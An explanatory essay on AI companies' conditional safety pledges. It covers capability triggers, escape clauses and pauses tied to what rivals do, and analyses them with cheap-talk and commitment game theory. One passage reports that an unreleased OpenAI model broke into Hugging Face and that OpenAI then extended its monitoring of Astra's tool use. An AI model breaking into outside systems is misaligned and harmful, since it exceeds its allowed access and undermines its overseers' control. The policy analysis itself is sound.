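# Do AI companies' conditional safety pledges constrain them, or are they mainly public relations?

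## What a conditional safety commitment is

A conditional safety commitment is a company's public promise to take a burdensome safety step if a stated condition comes true. Since 2018, companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to stop work on a model that proves dangerous, to help a safer rival that pulls ahead, or to slow down if everyone else does too. Critics think many of these promises earn goodwill without constraining the companies, because the condition will probably never come true. Defenders think the promises make it possible for companies to hold back together and give outsiders something to hold a company to.

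OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is one example. It is the company's frontier safety framework, a published policy on how it tests for and limits catastrophic risks from its most advanced models. OpenAI tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines a High and a Critical level of capability in each. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards, in most cases before release. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls the model would need.

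### The five parts of a pledge

A conditional safety commitment has five parts: a trigger, a promised act, someone who judges whether the trigger has occurred, a way of changing the text, and a consequence if the company breaks the commitment. A commitment that looks strong in one part can be weak in another.

The trigger is the condition that brings the promised step into force. In cybersecurity, OpenAI counts a model as Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. For AI research, meeting either of two tests is enough. The first is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is hard to measure. The second is a full model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept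 up for several months. OpenAI labels the second test a lagging indicator, and a pledge triggered only by it would take effect after months of the acceleration it was supposed to guard against.

The promised act is a pause, a temporary stop to training or releasing more capable models. Under this rule, development halts until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, so as worded, the company can end the halt by writing a standard. Other passages are stricter and require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. A critic of the 2025 text wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it "isn't much of a commitment", and that OpenAI had not yet figured out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

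OpenAI also judges whether the trigger has been met. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, reviews the test results and any other evidence, then makes a recommendation. Senior leadership can approve or reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. The group may consult outside experts but does not have to.

OpenAI can also rewrite its framework. The 2025 revision removed persuasion, so a model's ability to manipulate people no longer triggers any commitments under the framework. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to revise the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. But on 7 August 2026 it announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity, and eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When it rated Astra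 in September, it used the cybersecurity thresholds from the April 2025 version. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for the company's newer training practices as still in development.

The Preparedness Framework's clause on noncompliance provides only for an internal process. Employees can raise concerns, and OpenAI commits to investigating them and taking "appropriate and proportional corrective action". In May 2026, OpenAI set out how it meets its legal duties in California and the European Union in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements, so the company could break one of them without necessarily breaking the law.

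### What can set a pledge off

OpenAI's Critical rule is a capability-triggered commitment, a promise that depends on what a company's own model can do. It first took effect with Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet new security controls, while other work on the model continued. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed the Critical rating and judged its own safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

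Promises of this type are also called if-then commitments. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published a primer on them in 2024. The developer commits that if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development if it needs time to build them. The Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published in September 2023 follows this pattern.

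In the primer's worked example, the "tripwire" is a model's ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Once a model has this ability, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The weights need protecting because anyone who has them can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release the model, or even keep it, until it can. This probably means pausing development once there are warning signs that the tripwire is near.

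Stating a tripwire is easier than finding out whether a model has crossed it. The ideal experiment would give determined novices basic equipment and the model, and see whether they built a weapon more often than a control group without it. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so testers use easier substitutes, such as chemistry and biology questions. A model that does badly on the easy questions is unlikely to be a good weapons adviser, but a good score does not prove that it is one. A careful developer therefore leaves a buffer by acting when tests suggest the tripwire is close. The primer presents the arrangement as a compromise that gives real protections soon to people who expect the dangerous ability soon, while committing people who never expect it to little more than some testing.

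A competitor-triggered commitment depends instead on what rival companies do or fail to do. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, contains an early example. It promises that if a safety-minded project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. This was an idea under discussion and not yet a promise, but it would also depend on what rivals do. No company can bring about such a condition alone, so if each waits for the others, none may stop even if all are willing to.

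The trigger can also be the company's own belief. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, 2026). He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. After the last reason, he added in parentheses, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition depends on Anthropic's belief rather than a test score or a rival's actions, so only Anthropic can know when it has been met. If Anthropic did stop believing that AI can be built safely, the worry about authoritarian states would remain, and Amodei does not explain there why it would no longer count against stopping.

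The same essay contains an unconditional safety promise. Anthropic had committed to take in embedded evaluators whatever its rivals did. These are outside safety reviewers with lasting, employee-like access inside the company, and Anthropic had begun working with them by November. Outsiders can check that promise now, but they have nothing to check in the promise to stop until Anthropic announces that it has changed its view.

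### Escape clauses

An escape clause lifts or weakens a safeguard when rivals do not have it, whereas an if-then commitment brings a safeguard into force when a model becomes dangerous. The usual justification for an escape clause, called the marginal risk argument, is that if a rival already offers an equally dangerous model with poor protections, one more such model adds little danger, so the careful company would lose business by keeping its safeguards for almost no public benefit.

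OpenAI's clause applies if another developer releases a system at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, it must rigorously confirm that the situation has arisen, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause when the revision appeared.

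The framework also allows a similar result without OpenAI invoking its escape clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. A rival's carelessness could therefore lower the bar for a particular release, and OpenAI would not have to announce anything.

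Google DeepMind's wording is looser. Its current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, states that certain protections would reduce risk to society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When the company decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. The company argues that if those models are similarly capable and have few protections, the risk added by its own release "is likely low". It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights than it recommends, for instance where its measures "match or exceed" those that others apply to comparable models.

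So OpenAI has to remain more careful than the careless rival and tell the public, while Google DeepMind may match the rival, and the passages that allow this don't require it to tell the public. The difference matters more for accountability than for the level of safety, because under either wording the least careful company at the frontier lowers the standard the others have to meet. OpenAI says its extra conditions are meant to avoid "a race to the bottom". They do slow such a race, but a company that stays just above a falling standard is still lowering its own.

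Google DeepMind also decides for itself, through an internal "governance function", whether a risk is acceptable. It controls changes to its safety framework, which it reviews at least once a year. Its *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. One outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the newest version an improvement overall but found its governance section thin and its reliance on internal judgment unchanged.

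### The promise made in Seoul

Most of these frameworks are a single company's work, but a joint promise underlies them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. The text reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* shows that the commitments are voluntary.

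Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to state in it the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. If it could not keep risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* (2024). That is about as strong an action as a company can promise, but the trigger for it is much weaker because, as the law firm Freshfields noted in its summary, each company decides for itself which risks count as intolerable. A company could define its threshold to count only the danger its model adds to that of rivals' existing models, and then release a dangerous model without, by its own reckoning, breaking its promise.

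### Sincerity and effect

Arguments about these pledges often confuse whether a pledge is sincere with whether it has any effect. A pledge is sincere if the company intended to keep it when making it, and it has an effect if anyone acts differently because it exists. Either can be true without the other.

Even if Amodei fully means his parenthetical promise to stop, it requires nothing of anyone as long as Anthropic believes that safe AI is possible. The promise would constrain Anthropic more if the company also said what evidence would change its mind, or if the embedded evaluators found evidence that challenged this belief.

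A safety pledge can constrain a company even if the company made it insincerely. Suppose a company publishes a danger threshold purely to please regulators and customers. Its engineers still have to build tests for the threshold, its managers start to budget for the safeguards, and reporters learn which result to ask about. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the company may keep its pledge only because breaking it would do more harm to the company than keeping it.

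OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 shows that an outsider can sometimes trace a pledge's effect without knowing why the company made it. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Those delays are poor evidence of the pledge's own effect, because OpenAI was also responding to a break-in by another of its unreleased models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A smaller step is easier to attribute. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI extended its monitoring from training runs and tests to every use of Astra with software tools. It estimated that such monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever is monitored. OpenAI tied that expense to the threshold in its framework, regardless of what its leaders intended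 when they first published the framework in December 2023.

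## The case that these pledges bind companies little

Sceptics start from what a promise is likely to cost the company that makes it. Halting work on a leading model could cost billions of dollars, but the company pays only if several things happen in turn. The condition has to come true. The company, which usually judges this for itself, has to admit that it has. The clause also has to survive in the company's framework until that day. Multiplying these chances by the cost of acting gives the expected cost of the pledge on the day the company makes it:

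*expected cost = chance the condition occurs × chance the company admits it × chance the clause still stands × cost of acting*

Each chance assumes that the steps before it have happened.

Suppose a hypothetical company promises to halt its largest training run if every rival does the same, and a halt would cost it $20 billion. The condition has a 5% chance of being met. If it is met, there is a 50% chance that the company will deny it and a separate 50% chance that it will already have deleted the clause. The expected cost of the promise is therefore 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $250 million. If the company would bear that cost in five years and discounts future money at 10% a year, the promise costs about $155 million in today's terms.

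A company benefits immediately from making the promise. Customers think better of the company, researchers who worry about AI become easier to hire, and lawmakers see less need for strict rules. If these benefits are worth more than $250 million, the company gains by making the promise even if it has no wish to stop.

The company also controls two of the numbers, its chance of admitting that the condition has come true and its chance of using the clause. If it is only 10% likely to admit that the condition has come true, its expected cost falls to $50 million. A company that would certainly admit it and would never use the clause has an expected cost of $1 billion. The same pledge therefore costs an honest company more money, whereas a costly signal is an act that is more expensive for an insincere company than for a sincere one, so readers cannot tell from the pledge alone which kind of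 company wrote it.

### "If every other lab stops"

A promise to stop if everyone else does sets a demanding condition, so the 5% in the example is less harsh than it may look. If seven labs have to agree and each is 90% likely to do so, independently of the others, the chance that all seven agree is only 48%. If each is 80% likely to agree, the chance drops to 21%. For unanimity to be 90% likely, each lab would have to be about 98.5% likely to agree.

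| Chance that each lab agrees | Two labs all agree | Four labs all agree | Seven labs all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 70% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 48% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 21% |

Real labs' decisions are not independent, because the labs watch each other. A frightening accident could move them all at once, and if they always moved together, seven labs would be as likely to agree as one. Something like this happened on 12 September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Amodei published an essay that morning calling for pacing, which means continuing to develop models but slowing the rate at which they become more capable. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it. But they had endorsed the general idea of slowing down, and Berkowitz noted that it remained to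 be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

Making every lab's promise depend on all the others can also hinder agreement, because a single refusal releases everyone and the last lab yet to stop has the most to gain from continuing. Amodei's September essay also argued that companies in democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Berkowitz saw no sign of similar second thoughts in China.

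Labs that agreed to pause would still have to convince each other that they had stopped. Anthropic conceded in June 2026 that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). Rob Enderle, an industry analyst quoted in the article, thought a global pause was practically impossible because no superpower would accept the economic and military disadvantage.

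Anthropic warned that a company slowing down alone could make things worse if less careful developers carried on, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). That may be a good reason to slow down only if others do too, but this condition is still unlikely to be met.

### What cheap talk can tell a listener

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when anyone can make it freely and it binds nobody. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still carry information, depending on what the speaker wants the listener to believe. Sceptics often use the term as an insult, which is harsher than the theory warrants.

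Their example is a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco, which is filling one demanding job and one easy one. If Sally would be unhappy in a job that did not suit her, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and Rayco can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. An AI company that describes itself as willing to stop is in much the same position as Sally in the second case, because careful and careless companies both want regulators and customers to believe the statement.

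Most relationships fall between these extremes. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows something the listener does not and whose interests partly differ from the listener's. In equilibrium, the speaker reports only a range in which the truth lies, and the listener can learn more when their interests are closer. Farrell and Rabin explain why a vague report can be credible when a precise one cannot. If Sally could state her exact ability, she would always exaggerate a little. But if Rayco recognises only a few broad grades, claiming the next one up may put her in a job she cannot do, so she tells the truth.

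AI companies share some of the public's interests, since a catastrophe would hurt them too. So a company's broad warning, such as that its new model belongs to a different class of danger, can be informative even if nobody should trust the company's exact risk estimate.

A promise is harder to believe than a description, because the speaker can change course after making it. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests. A message is *self-signaling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if the listener's belief gives the speaker a reason to carry it out.

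In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. Farrell and Rabin describe two partners who each choose high or low effort. They earn 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack. If only one slacks, the slacker gets 8 and the other gets 5. Whatever the other does, each partner earns more by slacking, so saying "I will work hard if you will" doesn't change either partner's best choice.

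The stag hunt is a more hopeful model. Two hunters who both go after a stag get 9 each, and two who both hunt rabbits get 7 each. If only one goes after the stag, he gets nothing and the one hunting rabbits gets 8. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag does best by keeping it. But it is not self-signaling, because even a hunter who plans to catch rabbits gets more if the other goes after the stag, so he has a reason to make the same promise. Going after the stag is worthwhile only for a hunter who is more than 87.5% sure that the other will too. If a lab needed to be that sure that all six of its rivals would keep their pledges, each rival would have to be about 98% likely to do so.

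The value of a lab's conditional promise to stop depends on what the lab would prefer once its rivals had stopped. If it would rather race ahead, as in a prisoner's dilemma, the promise is worth nothing. If it would prefer that everyone stopped, as in a stag hunt, the promise could help bring that about. Sceptics assume the first case and the companies describe something closer to the second, but both kinds of company would make the same public statement.

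Farrell and Rabin also discuss a promise that closely resembles a competitor-triggered commitment. One of two rival firms tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The offer is self-committing if the two firms expect to keep competing and each would punish cheating by returning to full production. It still isn't self-signaling, because a firm gains from its rival's restraint even if it plans to cheat. Yet Farrell and Rabin take the offer seriously. They point out that antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and that experiments generally support the suspicion behind the law that such talk works. Regulators' concern about such talk counts against the view that companies' words never influence their rivals.

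### The critics' separate complaints

People who call the pledges public relations often mean different things. Some doubt that the companies would act, some object to who would be in charge, and others think the companies talk about safety to make money.

David Sacks doubts that the companies would act. Sacks chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology and was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026. Responding to Amodei's September essay late on the day it appeared, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they *were* the frontier, and that the "easiest way not to build superintelligence" was to "agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He rejected everything they wanted in return. Amodei had asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could hold safety talks, which Sacks described as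 permission to "form a cartel". Sacks also opposed any approval process that would replace product liability, which makes companies answer in court for harm their products do. If the companies did not slow down without government help, he wrote in a passage quoted by Berkowitz, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

Two days later he repeated the point to Bloomberg. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of that interview, reports his view that companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and should not expect legal favours in return. He was willing to accept transparency and auditing standards if the auditors were truly independent.

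In the same interview, Sacks called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic. If he is right, the condition for a joint slowdown is much easier to meet than in the seven-lab calculation, because two labs that are each 90% likely to agree will both agree 81% of the time. It would then be harder for the two companies to argue that unanimity is unattainable.

But Sacks's dare is a poor test of the companies' honesty. He also promoted the argument that same Saturday that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up, and a company that believed this would not slow down alone. Nor does he share the companies' alarm. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

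Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei means what he writes. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objects to letting the industry set its own pace. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. In the expected-cost sum, this is a low estimate of the chance that the clause is still in force.

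Karpf also has little faith in embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to bank supervisors, and Karpf replied that those supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it. He expected that if evaluators earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk, they would end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Karpf was predicting how an arrangement that had barely begun would turn out, and he assumed the pay gap, but his argument does not depend on anyone at Anthropic being dishonest.

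Karpf also judges how worried Amodei is by his plans to go public, writing that he "is not worried enough to delay going public." OpenAI looks better by that measure. On the weekend of Amodei's essay, Altman announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Yet Karpf trusts Altman less than Amodei, which suggests that even he finds the timing of a share sale a weak guide to character.

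*GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, put the companies' motive down to "maintaining market dominance". Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the front-runners wanted to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University said that a large established company can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests more easily than a newcomer can. The newspaper is partisan here, since Amodei's essay also supported keeping advanced chips from China. But Western critics reached a similar conclusion. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, a reprint from The Conversation, suggested that expensive standards and chip controls could block smaller competitors, and that a voluntary slowdown might put off a stricter law such as Senator Bernie Sanders's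 proposed ban on superintelligence.

The Global Times also argued that a company that believed in slowing down would act accordingly. It listed Anthropic's recent computing deals: $35 billion with Lambda, $45 billion with Nscale, about $1.25 billion a month to SpaceX, and more than $100 billion to Amazon over ten years. But computing power also serves existing customers, so a company can buy it and still develop new models more slowly. The stronger objection is that a company that owes such sums whether or not it trains anything has more reason to deny that the condition for a pause has been met.

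TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that four days after Amodei's essay, none of the companies had named a forthcoming model that would arrive later because of it. Anthropic did announce a small delay in November, but to its own use of new models in research. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes its rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

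### The share-sale charge

The complaint that safety warnings help sell shares predates the September essay. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark discussed AI systems that could design and train their own successors. They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American. That week the company also filed for a stock market listing, soon after a $65 billion funding round valued it at close to $1 trillion.

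OpenAI's timing was similar. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) noted that within two weeks both companies had issued warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public. The Miami Herald also observed that the safety messaging and the push for growth followed the same schedule.

SiliconANGLE asked two analysts about Anthropic's motive and got incompatible answers. Enderle thought the company was "hyping its capabilities to investors", since a company whose AI is about to start improving itself sounds like a good investment. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research wondered whether it wanted to freeze the market, which would help it keep its lead among business customers. Mueller's explanation makes sense only if the pause happens. Enderle's works best if investors believe the capability claim and ignore the talk of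 a pause, because a real pause would slow growth and probably lower the share price.

Both analysts were also judging something weaker than a pledge. Anthropic had asked for the option of an industrywide pause, though Fortune (2026) described it as urging one. The company had said it would help develop the systems that a credible slowdown would need, but it had not said when it would stop, so it had made no promise to stop that it could break.

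### Rare conditions and selfish motives

A promise can be sincere even if it is unlikely to take effect. Most people who insure their houses against fire never make a claim, but the policy is worth having because the insurer cannot decide on its own whether the house burned down, or rewrite the terms after a fire starts. In the invented example, the 5% therefore weakens the pledge less than the even odds that the company denies the condition has been met and the even odds that it deletes the clause. Competition can also make a company less candid about its own product. According to The Conversation's article, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max, and people died as a result.

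The comparison with insurance fails in one respect, because an AI company writes its own condition and can choose one it expects never to be met, whereas an insurer does not control how often houses catch fire. One way to check for this is to ask whether an easier condition would have served the company's stated purpose. For example, a lab that fears being overtaken needs restraint only from rivals close enough to overtake it. If its condition covers every lab in the world, it should be able to explain how the labs far behind it pose a threat.

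The 5% figure does not fit every kind of pledge, since Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level. The argument that pledge conditions are rarely met applies mainly to commitments triggered by competitors.

A selfish motive also doesn't show that a company will break its word. A shop may offer refunds only because they attract customers, and it will pay them for the same reason. A company that profits from a reputation for caution likewise has a reason to protect it. But the calculation changes when the pledge falls due. The company in the example took on an expected cost of $250 million when it made its pledge. Once the condition comes true, it faces the full $20 billion, and the goodwill it has already enjoyed is no reason to pay. Unless breaking the pledge would cost even more, a purely selfish company may drop it, even after keeping dozens of inexpensive ones. Anthropic has already dropped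 a promise to pause.

The sceptics' argument is therefore sound on how much a pledge constrains a company, though it is weak on what the company intends. If a company decides for itself whether the condition has been met, can edit the clause and would face few consequences for breaking it, outsiders should not count on the promise, however sincere its leaders are. Karpf can therefore accept Amodei's good faith without weakening the argument. The argument is most open to challenge in its assumption that a pledge does not change how likely its condition is to be met, because defenders reply that one company's pledge makes others more likely to follow.

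## The case that stated intentions still matter

Defenders of conditional promises argue that they suit a company that would like to slow down but would lose too much by doing so alone. If it promised to stop whatever its rivals did, it would have to break the promise or let them overtake it. A promise to stop if they stop requires almost nothing of the company while they race, and takes effect only when they are no longer pulling ahead. Sceptics object that such promises demand too little, but a company in this position may be unable to keep a more demanding one.

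In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing down.

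### Two labs and a binding promise

Suppose two labs each choose whether to pause or race. Each gets 4 points if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the lab that paused gets 0. The points stand for everything a lab cares about, including its profits and its own safety. Without promises, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, because it gets 5 instead of 4 if the other pauses and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 2, although both would have gotten 4 by pausing.

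Now suppose each lab can make a binding promise to pause if the other makes the same promise. A promise is binding if something outside the lab, such as a court, forces the lab to keep it. If both labs promise, both pause. If only one promises, its condition is unmet and it remains free to race. The table shows one lab's points for each of its choices.

| This lab's choice | Other lab makes the conditional promise | Other lab races regardless | Other lab pauses regardless |
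|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the conditional promise | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Races regardless | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Pauses regardless | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Making the promise is never worse for a lab than racing regardless, and it is 2 points better if the other lab promises too. Even if the chance of that is only 5%, the promise gains the lab 0.1 points on average. A lab that pauses regardless loses 1 or 2 points in every column.

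*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) illustrates the same result with a divorcing couple. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring the flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, and if both spouses do it, they settle peacefully.

Even a selfish lab should be willing to make a binding promise of this kind, so outsiders learn little about a lab's conscience when it agrees and more when it refuses. It may refuse because it thinks a joint pause would be worse for it than a joint race, or because it doubts that anyone could tell whether its rivals had paused. It may also fear antitrust law or a smaller company outside the agreement. A lab can state any of these reasons publicly for others to examine.

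### When nothing forces a lab to keep its word

Most of the companies' promises are not binding in this sense. Once the other lab has paused, a lab gets a payoff of 4 if it keeps its word and 5 if it continues racing. Each lab can foresee that the other would keep racing, so neither pauses and both return to a payoff of 2. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* makes a similar argument about a global pause, calling it a "robustly dominated strategy", meaning that another choice does better whatever the rivals do.

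That conclusion depends on racing alone being worth 5. It might be worth only 3, for instance because the lab fears losing control of a model it builds in a hurry, or expects its best researchers to leave. A lab whose rival has paused then gets 4 by pausing and 3 by racing, so it has a selfish reason to keep its promise.

As in the stag hunt, a lab still needs to be fairly sure that its rival will pause. If *q* is the chance that the other lab pauses, pausing yields 4*q* on average and racing yields 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so pausing is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. If public statements raised each lab's confidence in the other from 50% to 70%, they could therefore lead both labs to pause instead of race, without binding either. This is the strongest form of the defence, and it requires that racing alone yields less than a joint pause and that each lab believes the other's statement.

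Axios called the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", the version in which a lab that races alone gets 5. The petition is not evidence for that version over the other, because a lab that pauses alone gets 0 in both, and its staff could truthfully say in either that it cannot stop alone.

People in the same company may also disagree about the payoffs. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the petition, compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Anyone who believes that would value racing alone at far below 3, while a colleague who thinks the next model will be safe and hugely profitable might value it above 5. Whether a company keeps a promise to pause therefore depends on the views of whoever is in charge at the time.

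### Aumann's objection

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that talk should make no difference even in the friendlier version. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) quotes his view that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do". Like the hunter who plans to catch rabbits, a lab that secretly plans to race gains if its rival believes its promise, because it gets 3 instead of 2. A rival that was 50% confident the lab would cooperate should therefore still be 50% confident after hearing the promise.

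Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would help people cooperate anyway. Charness tested this by letting one player in each pair send the other a message. Messages worked well when senders announced a plan before choosing their move, but listeners trusted them much less when they knew the sender had already chosen. Laboratory volunteers are a weak guide to companies with billions at stake, but the difference suggests that a pledge is more believable if a company makes it before ordering the chips for its next training run.

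Verification, repeated dealings and reputation can all change what an AI company gains by lying, so they give defenders a better answer to Aumann than the goodwill of volunteers in laboratory experiments.

Suppose that opening its data centres to inspectors lowers a lab's payoff by 1.5 points, and that racing alone gives a lab 3 points. A lab that lets inspectors in and then races ends up with 1.5, less than the 2 it would have had without promising anything. If it lets them in and pauses, it ends up with 2.5. A rival that sees a lab let inspectors in therefore has good reason to expect it to pause.

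This does not work if racing alone is worth 5 points. A cheating lab that its rival believes gets 5 points minus whatever the inspections subtract, so they must subtract more than 3 to bring its total below 2. An honest lab would never accept such inspections, because it gains only 2 points from a joint pause. In this version, the inspectors have to catch the cheat early enough for the other lab to start racing again. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reported in August that a small group of engineers was working on technology for this purpose. It is hard to tell whether a paused rival is using its computers for safety research or for cheating, a difficulty raised in the discussion of *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*.

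Repeated dealings can help even if racing alone pays 5. Suppose the labs choose again every month, and each will race for good once it catches the other cheating. If a lab catches cheating within a month, the cheat gains 1 point that month and loses 2 points in every later month. Let *w* be the weight a lab gives to next month compared with this one. Honesty pays if

*w* ≥ (5 − 4) / (5 − 2) = 1/3.

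If cheating stays hidden for *k* months, the condition becomes *w*ᵏ ≥ 1/3. If *w* is 0.9, for example because the race has a 10% chance of ending each month, the promise holds as long as cheating is discovered within ten months. But this assumes that no secret head start decides the race. A lab that expected one hidden training run to give it an unbeatable lead would have little reason to care what its rivals did afterwards, and some people in the industry expect self-improving AI to provide such a lead.

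A lab that breaks its promise may also damage its reputation with staff, customers and regulators. If departing staff, wary customers or stricter regulation lower its payoff from racing alone by more than 1 point, that payoff falls below 4 and the lab does better to keep its word. Making the promise public can itself create some of that loss, because more people will know if the lab breaks it. But nobody has shown that a damaged reputation would hurt a company as much as the halt it had promised.

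### Promises that refer to each other

A conditional promise can also fail because of its wording. If two labs each promise to pause if the other does, they keep their word whether they both pause or both race forever. Kalai and colleagues point out this problem in the prisoner's dilemma. They also describe two shops that each advertise that they will charge $50 less than any competitor, which they can't both do. They solve the problem by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than its eventual action.

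In a self-ratifying commitment, each lab announces that it will stop developing more powerful AI once every major lab has committed to the same policy. No lab has to stop first, and the pause takes effect when the last major lab commits.

A self-ratifying commitment also removes the last lab's temptation to hold out. If the others had already paused, the holdout would get 5 for as long as it kept racing. Under this commitment, the others keep racing until the last lab signs, so if the commitment is binding, that lab gets 2 by refusing and 4 by signing. Every lab still has to agree, which is unlikely if there are many, but no lab can refuse and benefit from the others' restraint.

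Tennenholtz (2004) worked out a formal version in *Program Equilibrium*. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and, with the labs' payoffs, each gets 4. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 2. Neither player can gain by switching, so they cooperate even though they play only once.

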